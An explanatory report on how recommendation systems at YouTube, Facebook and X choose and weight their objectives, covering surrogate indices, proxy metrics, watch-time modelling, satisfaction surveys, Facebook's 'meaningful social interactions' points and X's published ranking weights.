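With six quarters of data, the index was nearly right, while the short-term effect was almost twice the true figure because the programme's benefits faded. With one quarter of data, the index was much too low. The test was fairly easy because the long-term outcome was an average over 36 quarters, and the first six were already known.

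Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions because they had the full nine years of data. With six quarters, surrogacy passed, but comparability failed a statistical test, although the discrepancy was only about one percentage point. Ordinary users of the method can't check the assumptions, because neither of their datasets contains both the version and the long-term outcome. Without assuming surrogacy, the researchers could conclude from six quarters only that the effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so most of what the method seemed to show came from that assumption.

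Hidden causes are a particular problem for online services. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily this week and will probably still use it in six months, so the older records exaggerate what a change in this week's use would achieve. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a company could increase engagement while reducing retention, which is known as the surrogate paradox. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, forecasts from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases with such unrecorded causes, but it requires its own assumptions.

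An index can be wrong about the size of an effect and still lead to good decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. A rule fitted directly to the first six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Two of the organisations at the workshop also found that their indices usually led to the right launch decisions, but such checks often have too little data to reveal a serious fault.

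### Choosing a measure from past experiments

A company with many finished experiments can avoid some of these problems by asking which short-term measure moved in line with the long-term one when it changed the product. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They define the quality of a short-term measure as the correlation between its observed effect in a test and the true long-term effect:

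quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true short-term and true long-term effects. Noise is the variance due to chance within a test, and signal is how much the true short-term effects vary across tests. Larger tests have less noise, so the best measure depends on test size. The figures below are illustrative.

| Measure | r | Quality in a small test | Quality with 20 times as many users |
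|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (noise/signal 0.2, then 0.01) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Sessions per user (noise/signal 8, then 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

In the small test, clicks are the better guide even though they agree less well with the long-term outcome. This conflict appears to be common. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that the more sensitive a short-term measure was, the less well it detected movement in the long-term one. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) combines the two measures in experiments that record both. Its method gives more weight to the company's main measure as the test gets larger, and less as the short-term measure gets better. Netflix has used this method.

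A less obvious problem with past experiments is that one group may happen to contain more keen users. That group will then have more clicks and more later visits, even if the two versions are identical. Across many tests, this makes clicks look like a cause of visits. Analysts can avoid the error by randomly splitting each test's users into two halves, then comparing the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on visits in the other. Real effects are the same in both halves, but a chance excess of keen users in one half doesn't make a similar excess more likely in the other.

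These methods also assume that new experiments resemble old ones. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as assumptions that the link between short-term and long-term outcomes stays the same across versions and experiments. Teams that know which measure decides a launch have a reason to raise it in ways that break that link. In one workshop participant's example, a company finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay.

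Companies also stop obviously harmful experiments early, so their records contain few long-term results for changes that made the product worse. A method that learns from those records therefore has few examples like the Bing bug. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least some long experiments to check any short-term measure, and prefer simple measures whose movements people can explain.

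Even a perfect forecast would only be as useful as the long-term outcome the company chose to predict. The standard problem at the workshop was to predict a service's number of daily users six months later. If people keep returning to a search engine that has competitors, that is fairly good evidence that they found what they needed. Returning is weaker evidence for a service that people open out of habit and may later wish they had used less.

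## YouTube: from clicks to viewing time to surveyed satisfaction

YouTube's recommendation system picks the videos for a person's home page and the "Up Next" list beside the video they are watching. Its stated goal is to help people find videos that they want to watch and that give them value. YouTube measured this first by views, then by viewing time, and later by viewing time that people say was worthwhile. Nearly all the published figures on these changes come from the company.

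### Views

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to increase views, which rewarded enticing titles and thumbnails. In a 2012 interview with WNYC Studios, Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director at YouTube, described a video whose thumbnail showed a boxing knockout but in which someone only talked about the fight. The interviewer also asked about the "Reply Girls", who drew clicks with revealing thumbnails and copied the tags of popular videos.

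Misleading videos could also raise the number of views, because people who didn't find what they wanted kept clicking. In a 2021 blog post, YouTube gave the example of a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one video after another of people discussing it. Each click adds a view, just as poor results at Bing added queries.

### The switch to viewing time

In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour those that people went on to watch. YouTube says it later began to adjust search in the same way. The new aim was to lengthen the whole viewing session, including videos watched after the recommended one.

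Views immediately fell by 20%, which the company accepted in order to give people more value. With 20% fewer views, the average view has to be 25% longer to keep total viewing time the same. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, an increase of 17%, and that total time on the site had fallen. But in a 2012 post for video makers, YouTube said that viewing time across the site increased immediately. Softpedia and YouTube may have looked at different periods or counted time differently. The company later told Business Insider that viewing time had grown by 50% a year since the switch, though it might have grown quickly under the old target too.

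Some video makers shortened their videos so that people would watch a larger share of them, while others lengthened theirs to gain more viewing time. YouTube advised against both, pointing out that a long video is harder to keep interesting.

### How a yes-or-no model learns viewing time

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), three Google engineers, explained how YouTube predicted viewing time in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*.

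They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each example is an impression, meaning that YouTube has shown one video to one person as a suggestion. The model produces a number p between 0 and 1, which would normally estimate the chance of a click. But the engineers weighted each clicked impression by its viewing time T and gave each unclicked one a weight of 1:

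loss = −Σ T log p (clicked) − Σ log(1 − p) (not clicked)

Suppose N impressions have the same features and k of them led to a click. To find the p that makes the loss smallest, set its slope to zero:

ΣT / p = (N − k) / (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the odds, which are p divided by 1 − p:

odds = ΣT / (N − k) = E(T) / (1 − c)

Here E(T) is the average viewing time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero, and c is the click rate, k/N. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) sets out this derivation and gives c as around 0.01 for YouTube, so the odds are only about 1% higher than E(T). After training, the engineers rank videos by the model's odds instead of p.

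The illustrative figures below are for three videos, each with 1,000 impressions.

| Video | Clicks | Seconds watched per click | Seconds per impression | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Five-minute highlights | 10 | 300 | 3.00 | 3.03 |
| One-hour commentary | 8 | 600 | 4.80 | 4.84 |

For the highlights, the odds are 3,000/990, or 3.03, close to the true average of 3.00 seconds. The corresponding p is about 0.75, although only 1% of people clicked, because with the weights p is no longer the probability of a click. The misleading video ranks first by clicks but last by viewing time.

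The approximation is accurate only when the click rate is low. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that full-screen services which play videos automatically have no reliable click labels. Zhan and colleagues adapted the method for Kuaishou, a Chinese service of this kind, by counting a view as positive if it was longer than 60% of all views. About 40% of examples are then positive, so the odds are about 1.67 times the expected viewing time.

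This error can change the ranking because the odds are too high by a larger factor for videos with a larger share of positive views. Two videos that both average 12 seconds of viewing time get odds of 15 and 30 if their shares of positive views are 20% and 60%. Zhan and colleagues correct this by training a second model to predict the chance of a positive view and multiplying the odds by one minus that chance.

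### Why viewing time favours long videos

In the table, the commentary ranks above the highlights even though viewers watch a sixth of the commentary and all of the highlights. At Kuaishou, Zhan and colleagues found that the mix of videos shown had shifted towards longer ones over 11 months. Long videos also get larger weights in training, and showing them more often produces more training examples of them, which can strengthen the preference for long videos.

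Their remedy is to group videos of similar length and predict how long a view will last relative to other views in its group. Watching for 50 seconds might be a long view for a one-minute video but a short one for a ten-minute video. The system then converts this relative position back into seconds. The method makes predictions more accurate, and Kuaishou adopted it, but the system still ranks videos by predicted seconds, so if two videos suit a person equally well, the longer one will usually still rank higher.

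Some outside evidence points to a similar tendency at YouTube. Pew Research Center (2018) started from videos on popular English-language channels and followed one of five recommendations at random, four times in a row. Across 174,117 sequences, the recommended videos became progressively longer and more popular. This suggests that length still mattered after YouTube had begun to use surveys, though it doesn't measure what people watched, because they don't choose at random.

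### Asking people whether the time was well spent

In his 2021 account, Goodrow admits that people sometimes regret what they watch, such as when they stay up late with random videos instead of learning a language. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Arab News reported that a measure based on a massive, continuing survey became part of the system in January 2017.

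In the survey, YouTube asks people to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and then asks why if the rating is low or high. Only videos with four or five stars count towards what YouTube calls "valued watchtime". Suppose 5% of the viewing time for the misleading video in the table comes from people who give it four or five stars, compared with 90% for the highlights and 40% for the commentary. Valued viewing time per impression is then 0.03, 2.70 and 1.92 seconds respectively, so the highlights move to the top.

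The cut-off at four stars is part of g, so half an hour of a three-star video counts for nothing, while half an hour of a four-star one counts in full. One person's three stars may be another's four. Viewers may also be asked for a rating before they feel any regret about a whole evening of videos. Even so, ratings can distinguish long viewing that people value from long viewing that they don't, unlike viewing time alone.

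According to Christakopoulou (2020), people answer only roughly 2% of surveys on Google's systems, so engineers train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers it kept out of training.

This test can't show whether people who answer the survey resemble people who don't. Suppose 10,000 people watch a video and 6,000 are satisfied. If 3% of satisfied viewers answer and 0.5% of the others do, YouTube receives 180 good ratings and 20 poor ones. A model that predicts 90% satisfaction will match the held-back answers almost perfectly, although only 60% of viewers are satisfied.

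Engineers can correct for some of this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond, as search engines do for results that people rarely examine. This works if age or past activity explains who responds, but not if people stay silent because they are dissatisfied, since YouTube doesn't know who those people are. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes several attempts to deal with scarce and unrepresentative answers.

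### Why satisfaction doesn't always decide

YouTube would overrule its satisfaction predictions for some videos even if the predictions were perfect and everyone answered the surveys honestly. Goodrow writes that a person may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube doesn't want to recommend them.

Human evaluators follow public guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube trains models on these judgements and applies the models across the site. It lowers the rank of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and raises authoritative sources on news topics. The ranking therefore has a second goal, information quality, with separate labels that come from these evaluators.

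The company says the two goals seldom conflict. In its surveys, very few viewers found borderline content satisfying. When it demoted sensational tabloid-style videos, viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. After it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended to them from channels they didn't subscribe to.

The rule is still needed despite these averages, because recommendations are personal. An accurate satisfaction model would recommend a flat-earth video to the few people who would give it five stars. Someone has to decide whether their satisfaction should count, and a survey of viewers can't settle that. The company's figures show that the rule reduced viewing of these videos, but not whether the evaluators drew the line in the right place.

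### Combining the predictions

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranking system with competing objectives. For each video, the system predicts engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. One neural network makes all the predictions. It contains several smaller networks, called "experts", and each prediction uses its own mixture of them, so the predictions of clicks and likes can share some of what the network learns. A small additional part estimates the effect of position bias, and the system leaves out that estimate when it ranks new videos.

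The system then multiplies the predictions, using weights that engineers set by hand. Unlike in the weighted sum from the search example, one very low prediction can give a video a low combined score even if the video does well on everything else.

Mozilla cites the 2019 paper in arguing that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. The paper does show that clicks and viewing time remained in the ranking after YouTube began talking about satisfaction. But Google did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each prediction counted.

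Google later replaced the hand-designed formula on YouTube with a small model that learns how to combine the predictions. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, train it on satisfaction with the videos a person watches, including later ones. It treats a person as going down the list and, at each video, clicking, leaving or moving on. For one objective, the score is

score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × (V_click − V_leave)

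where V_click is the expected future satisfaction if the person clicks on the video, and V_leave is the expected future satisfaction if they leave the list. A person who leaves may find something good through the home page or search, so V_leave is usually not zero.

Suppose V_leave is 10. Video G has V_click = 12, and half the people who stop at it click while the other half leave, so it scores 0.5 × (12 − 10) = 1. Video H has V_click = 11, and 75% of the people who stop at it click while the rest leave, so it scores 0.75 × (11 − 10) = 0.75. G ranks first. If engineers ignored V_leave, G would score 6 and H would score 8.25. H would then rank first because more people click it, even though they would have been nearly as satisfied without it.

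Wu and colleagues tested this by setting V_leave to zero. Satisfaction credited to the list beside the video rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, so a team judged only on its own list would have launched the worse version.

The first version of the learned model improved YouTube's satisfaction measure by 0.21% over the old formula, and the click-or-leave calculation added another 0.66%. These gains come from live tests on a huge service, where small improvements can matter. But the tests lasted only weeks, and the training reward and the measure used to judge the result both follow the same earlier work on satisfaction. If that work is wrong about what people value, the test results will be wrong in the same way.

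YouTube's current help page lists two goals: helping viewers find videos they want to watch, and maximising their long-term satisfaction. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, a YouTube director named Beaupré describes the objective as long-term value, which the company judges by whether people return and feel the service was worthwhile. Beaupré also says that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value".

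### The wording of the question at Meta

Facebook's short-video service, Reels, also uses surveys in its ranking. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Reels asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Engineers convert each rating to a yes or no and train a small model to predict it, using the main system's existing predictions as features.

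According to the survey, 48.3% of the videos that Meta's previous rules identified as matching a person's interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%, which means that more than a third of the videos it identified as matches were still wrong by the survey's standard. It also found 66.1% of the matching videos, up from 45.4%. In a live test with more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The test shows that the model's predictions were good enough to change people's answers, although better ratings are to be expected from a system trained on them.

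Meta researchers also tested how much the wording of a survey question matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from people in 18 countries. The researchers checked whether adding a person's answer to other data about them helped predict whether they would watch videos again the next day.

| Survey answer added | Correct predictions |
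|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The researchers trained a model to predict answers to it, then ranked videos higher if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76 and lower if it was below 0.38. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and negative feedback fell by about 1.5%.

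This gives a company that wants people to come back a good reason to ask about returning. It is a weaker reason to think that the question measures satisfaction best, since people also return out of habit. Knowing whether a video was worth someone's time did not improve the forecast, which suggests that satisfaction and returning don't always go together, at least over a day. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term value.

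### Ranking from written instructions

Even with surveys, engineers must turn a goal into a numerical label. A language model can instead follow an instruction in ordinary words and reorder a list of videos without further training. Beaupré told Search Engine Journal in 2025 that YouTube was already using language-model technology to make recommendations more relevant. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) independently tested how such instructions affect the ranking of political videos.

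The researchers began with the YouTube histories of 128 American adults, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Automated accounts had replayed these histories and saved the top 30 recommendations after each video. The researchers took sequences of ten watched videos, plus the next one the person watched, and kept the 9,848 sequences from 97 people that had enough political or social content. They gave three language models short summaries of the ten videos and the 30 recommendations. In one prompt, they asked the models to rank the recommendations by how well they matched the person's recent viewing. In the other, they also asked for a wider range of topics and political views, and for conspiratorial or extreme videos to be ranked lower.

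The main results cover people whose recent viewing leaned right, because there were too few left-leaning viewing sequences for reliable estimates. Each figure below is an AUROC, which here means the chance that a video of the given kind ranks above one of another kind. The ranges cover the results from all three models.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Personal match only | Match with the added instructions |
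|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the next one watched | 0.50 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |
| On the main topics of recent viewing | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |

Asking only for a personal match made the lists more relevant, but it also moved politically like-minded videos up. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not do so significantly. The added instructions moved such videos down with all three models. They also removed most of the gain in relevance, but the lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's. The political range at the top of the lists was not detectably wider than YouTube's.

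The comparison with YouTube favours the language models less than it appears to, because YouTube doesn't try to rank videos by similarity to the next one watched. In the 1.1% of sequences where the next video was among the recommendations, YouTube ranked it well above chance.

The researchers used artificial sequences to make the models choose between videos on the same topic from the opposite political side and videos on other topics from the same side. The models prioritized the topic for abortion and immigration, but for elections they tended to follow the political side, although the prompt didn't ask them to. When a prompt explicitly asked for partisan videos, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. An instruction to "match this person's interests" therefore leaves the model to fill in part of the target, and the result can vary with the subject and the model.

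Checking a written objective also requires labels. GPT-4o-mini flagged videos as conspiratorial or extreme, and human judges agreed with 62% of the flags, though their initial agreement with each other was only moderate (κ = 0.44). The same model was one of the three rankers, but the added instructions had a larger effect on the other two, so a shared bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. No viewers saw the new lists, so the experiment can't show whether people would have watched the videos or thought their time well spent.

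## Facebook and X: feeds sorted by a weighted sum of predicted reactions

Facebook and X (called Twitter until July 2023) have both sorted posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, like the one in the search example. Google did not publish YouTube's weights, but a former Facebook employee leaked Facebook's, and X released its own.

### Why Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, people on Facebook were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than they used to. In response, staff rebuilt the ranking of the News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open Facebook, around a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz describes the change in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), using internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager.

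Facebook announced the change on January 11, 2018, as a way to prioritize posts from friends, family and groups. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that the company had been slightly overvaluing the time people spent on Facebook and undervaluing their interactions with each other. Facebook presented personal connection as the goal, but the internal problem was falling engagement. Counting comments and reactions addresses that problem directly, but it serves personal connection only if people are glad to have those comments and reactions.

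Staff had just over a month to decide how many points each action should get. A note dated December 21, 2017, gives the point values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A significant comment was one with at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You are a complete disgrace" would count but "Congratulations, Mum!" would not. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was still worth 9 points.

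According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, Facebook gave emoji reactions such as "love", "sad", "wow" and "angry" five times the weight of a like because choosing one takes an extra step and suggests that the post made a stronger emotional impression. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a strong impression can also be negative.

### What the surveys measured

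Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive". People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, so staff used the answers when adjusting the multipliers for closeness. Many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and that person's friends. Facebook still gave a plain reshare five times the points of a like.

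The scale also drew on experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments. Analysts used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. An action could therefore earn points because it encouraged the author to post again. This is a sensible way to reverse a decline in posting, but it doesn't measure whether readers benefit from seeing the post.

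Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noted that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Unlike YouTube, which surveyed people about particular videos, Facebook surveyed them about kinds of interaction, so their answers could not distinguish a post that started a friendly conversation from one that started a quarrel.

A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. She said that significant research had led to it and that the company had run three tests on some users before launch, with the scale at different strengths.

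### Points for anger

Suppose the system has to rank three posts, and Facebook changes the points for an angry reaction but keeps the other weights at their 2018 values. The figures are illustrative and leave out the multipliers for closeness.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an angry reaction | Chance of a significant comment | Score with angry = 5 | Score with angry = 1.5 | Score with angry = 0 |
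|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 0.20 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Infuriating news story | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Post that starts an argument | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

At 5 points, the news story ranks above the photo even though people like the photo four times as often. Cutting the points to 1.5 moves the photo above the news story. The argument still ranks first even when an angry reaction is worth 0 points, because people argue in comments and each significant comment is worth 30 points.

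A Facebook employee had asked in advance whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

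Facebook also tried to push bad posts down by halving their scores. Halving a post's score moves it down only if other posts have scores between the old score and the new one. This worked for most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working".

### How publishers and parties adapted

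A ranking rule also affects what people produce. The November 2018 memo predicted that some publishers would take "the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". By April 2019, an internal note reported that several European political parties believed the change had made politics worse. They said engagement with positive and policy posts had fallen dramatically, so they were publishing far more negative material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning.

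The Polish figure is one team's estimate, and parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, but the complaint came from more than one country. A hypothetical example shows the incentive to attack rivals. Suppose that under the new ranking a post about policy reaches 4,000 people and an attack on a rival reaches 16,000. A party that posts equal numbers of each reaches an average of 10,000 people per post. If 80% of its posts are attacks, the average rises to 13,600.

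Facebook's tests before the launch could not have shown this, because they changed the ranking for a subset of users while publishers and parties kept writing for the old ranking. Experiments after the launch would understate the effect of MSI, because people switched back to the old ranking would still see the more negative posts that parties now wrote.

Ordinary users also adapt to ranking. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an employee's 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?". The employee wrote that people use Facebook less as soon as the company turns ranking off, but also that ranking changes what it means to add a friend, because accepting a request has almost no downside when the feed hides posts from people you have little in common with. Other employees disagreed in the comments. If the employee is right,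 a feed without ranking looks bad partly because ranking has led people to fill their friend lists with near-strangers.

### How Facebook changed the weights

MSI at first succeeded by its own measures. According to a November 2019 research note, it increased interactions between users throughout 2018, along with daily users, revenue and time spent on the News Feed. But in April 2018, staff found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they were mixing MSI with more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase the number of sessions.

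Staff also found that an action could mean different things in different places. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, yet as late as December 2019 every reaction had the same weight. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it announced internally that the weight would fall to zero. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. In other internal notes, staff discussed removing "engagement bait" and bullying from the measure.

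The choice of zero was partly about public relations. According to a planning document from July 2020, staff asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". The company's data scientists found that after angry reactions stopped counting, people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

Facebook told CNN that it continually updates MSI in response to research and users' feedback. Spokesperson Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to understand which posts create negative experiences so that it could show fewer of them, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

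More recently, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists, as one of its significant predictions, how long a person will spend looking at a post. People can also press "Show more" or "Show less" to temporarily raise or lower the scores of similar posts, so the system can use their stated preferences as well as their behaviour.

### The formula Twitter published in 2023

Twitter released much of the code for its "For You" feed on March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that the most important part was the formula for combining predicted actions, which no major social network had published before. Models predicted ten actions a person might take on a tweet, and the formula gave each action a weight. These are seven of the ten weights.

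| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Visit the author's profile and like or reply to something there | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as "show less often" | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Some accounts give a different weight for a reply. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, puts it at 27 retweets, not 13.5. Messing was writing within days of the release, and Twitter soon changed the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports the change and gives 13.5 as the new value, so both figures were probably right when people copied them.

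If only likes and replies are counted, a tweet with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.0675, or about 0.12. A tweet with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.015 + 0.27, or about 0.29, so it ranks higher even though it is less than a third as likely to be liked. As on Facebook, the replies could be grateful or abusive.

Unlike Facebook's 2018 scale, Twitter's formula subtracted points for predicted negative feedback. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report takes 0.369 off the score, which would put the second tweet below zero. Narayanan thought the heavy weight on negative feedback was good for users, since they could improve their feeds by taking some time to tell the system what they didn't want. But the penalty only affects posts that people reject, so someone who argues with a post every day and never presses "show less often" will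 keep getting similar posts.

Besides computing the published sum, the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Narayanan warned against assuming that this gave the tweets two to four times the audience, because the effect on reach depends on how close the competing scores are and on how people respond.

Messing also found code that measured how often the feed showed tweets from particular groups of accounts. One group consisted of Musk alone, and others covered prominent Democrats and Republicans. These statistics went to the system that Twitter had used to decide which changes to launch, so a change that reduced Musk's audience may have been harder to launch, regardless of the weights. Twitter removed this code soon after the release.

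### The model X described in 2026

X published the code for a new version in January 2026 and extended it in May. X (2026) states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The old model used thousands of signals that engineers had prepared about the tweet, its author and the author's network. The new model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. X adapted its design from Grok, its sister company xAI's language model. It takes as input a record of what a person has recently liked, replied to and shared, and learns which patterns matter.

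The ranking then runs as follows:

1. The system collects recent posts from accounts the person follows, and searches the rest of X for posts that resemble what the person has engaged with.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts the person has blocked or muted.
3. For each remaining post, the transformer estimates the chance of each action. X's description lists 15, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, blocking the author and reporting the post.
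4. The system combines the chances in a weighted sum, with negative weights for actions such as blocking and reporting.
5. It adjusts the totals, sorts the posts and makes a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

The transformer scores each post using the person's history but not the other candidates, so X can store scores and reuse them when someone refreshes the feed. But the model also can't detect when two posts repeat each other. The probability ranking principle has the same weakness, as the "Michael Jordan" example showed.

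Neither release included the weights, so a reader could see that replies counted but not whether they counted more than likes. PPC Land (2026) reported that X had withheld the weights in January, and *x just open sourced its algorithm* found them missing again in May. Researchers told Engadget that the January release was of little use for understanding how X worked (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

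X published the weights in August 2026, along with its filters and more of its ranking code, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table combines figures from three sources: Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026); *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code; and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's reading of successive releases.

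| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying to an original post, if reader and author follow each other | 20 |
| Other replies, quoting, or sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second spent looking at the post | 0.004 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

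The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance of an action, not by a count of actions that have already happened. Press accounts misread it when they turned the weights into exchange rates, such as one copied link being worth 40 likes. If a person has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the link adds 0.02. A 0.01% chance of a report subtracts 0.023, less than half of what the 10% chance of a like adds, even though the weight for a report is 468 times the size of the weight for a like. According to comments in the code, rare actions have large weights partly because their predicted chances would otherwise be too small to affect the order.

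### What people at X still decide

The transformer took over the work of finding signals that predict an action. People still choose which actions to predict and what each is worth. They also adjust the total afterwards, which makes the claim to have removed most heuristics look generous. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several of these adjustments in the August code:

- X multiplies the score of a post from an account the person doesn't follow by 0.75. It does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the person does follow.
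- An author's second post in the feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a minimum of 25%.
- The system may lift one new post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th place, so that it can collect some reactions.
- Another step spreads out posts that are too similar. A setting between 0 and 1 says how much the score should count against variety, and X has it at 0.65.

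The transformer scores each post independently, without comparing it to the others. The second and fourth rules restore some of that comparison. The third addresses the problem, described in the search section, that pages nobody sees never get the clicks that would raise their ranking.

The extra points for replies between people who follow each other are a decision of the same kind. A reply ordinarily has a weight of 5, and X adds 15. This favours a friend's post only if the model predicts that the user will reply to it. No training data could show that conversations between friends deserve four times the weight of others, so somebody at X decided this.

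X has kept changing the weights. Mick reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and then −55.72 after late November. The first two steps were increases of exactly 10%, which looks more like a manual adjustment than a new estimate. Over the same period, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore grew relative to the weight for following an author, which stayed at 4, but fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. Only these ratios matter, because doubling every weight would leave the order of the posts unchanged.

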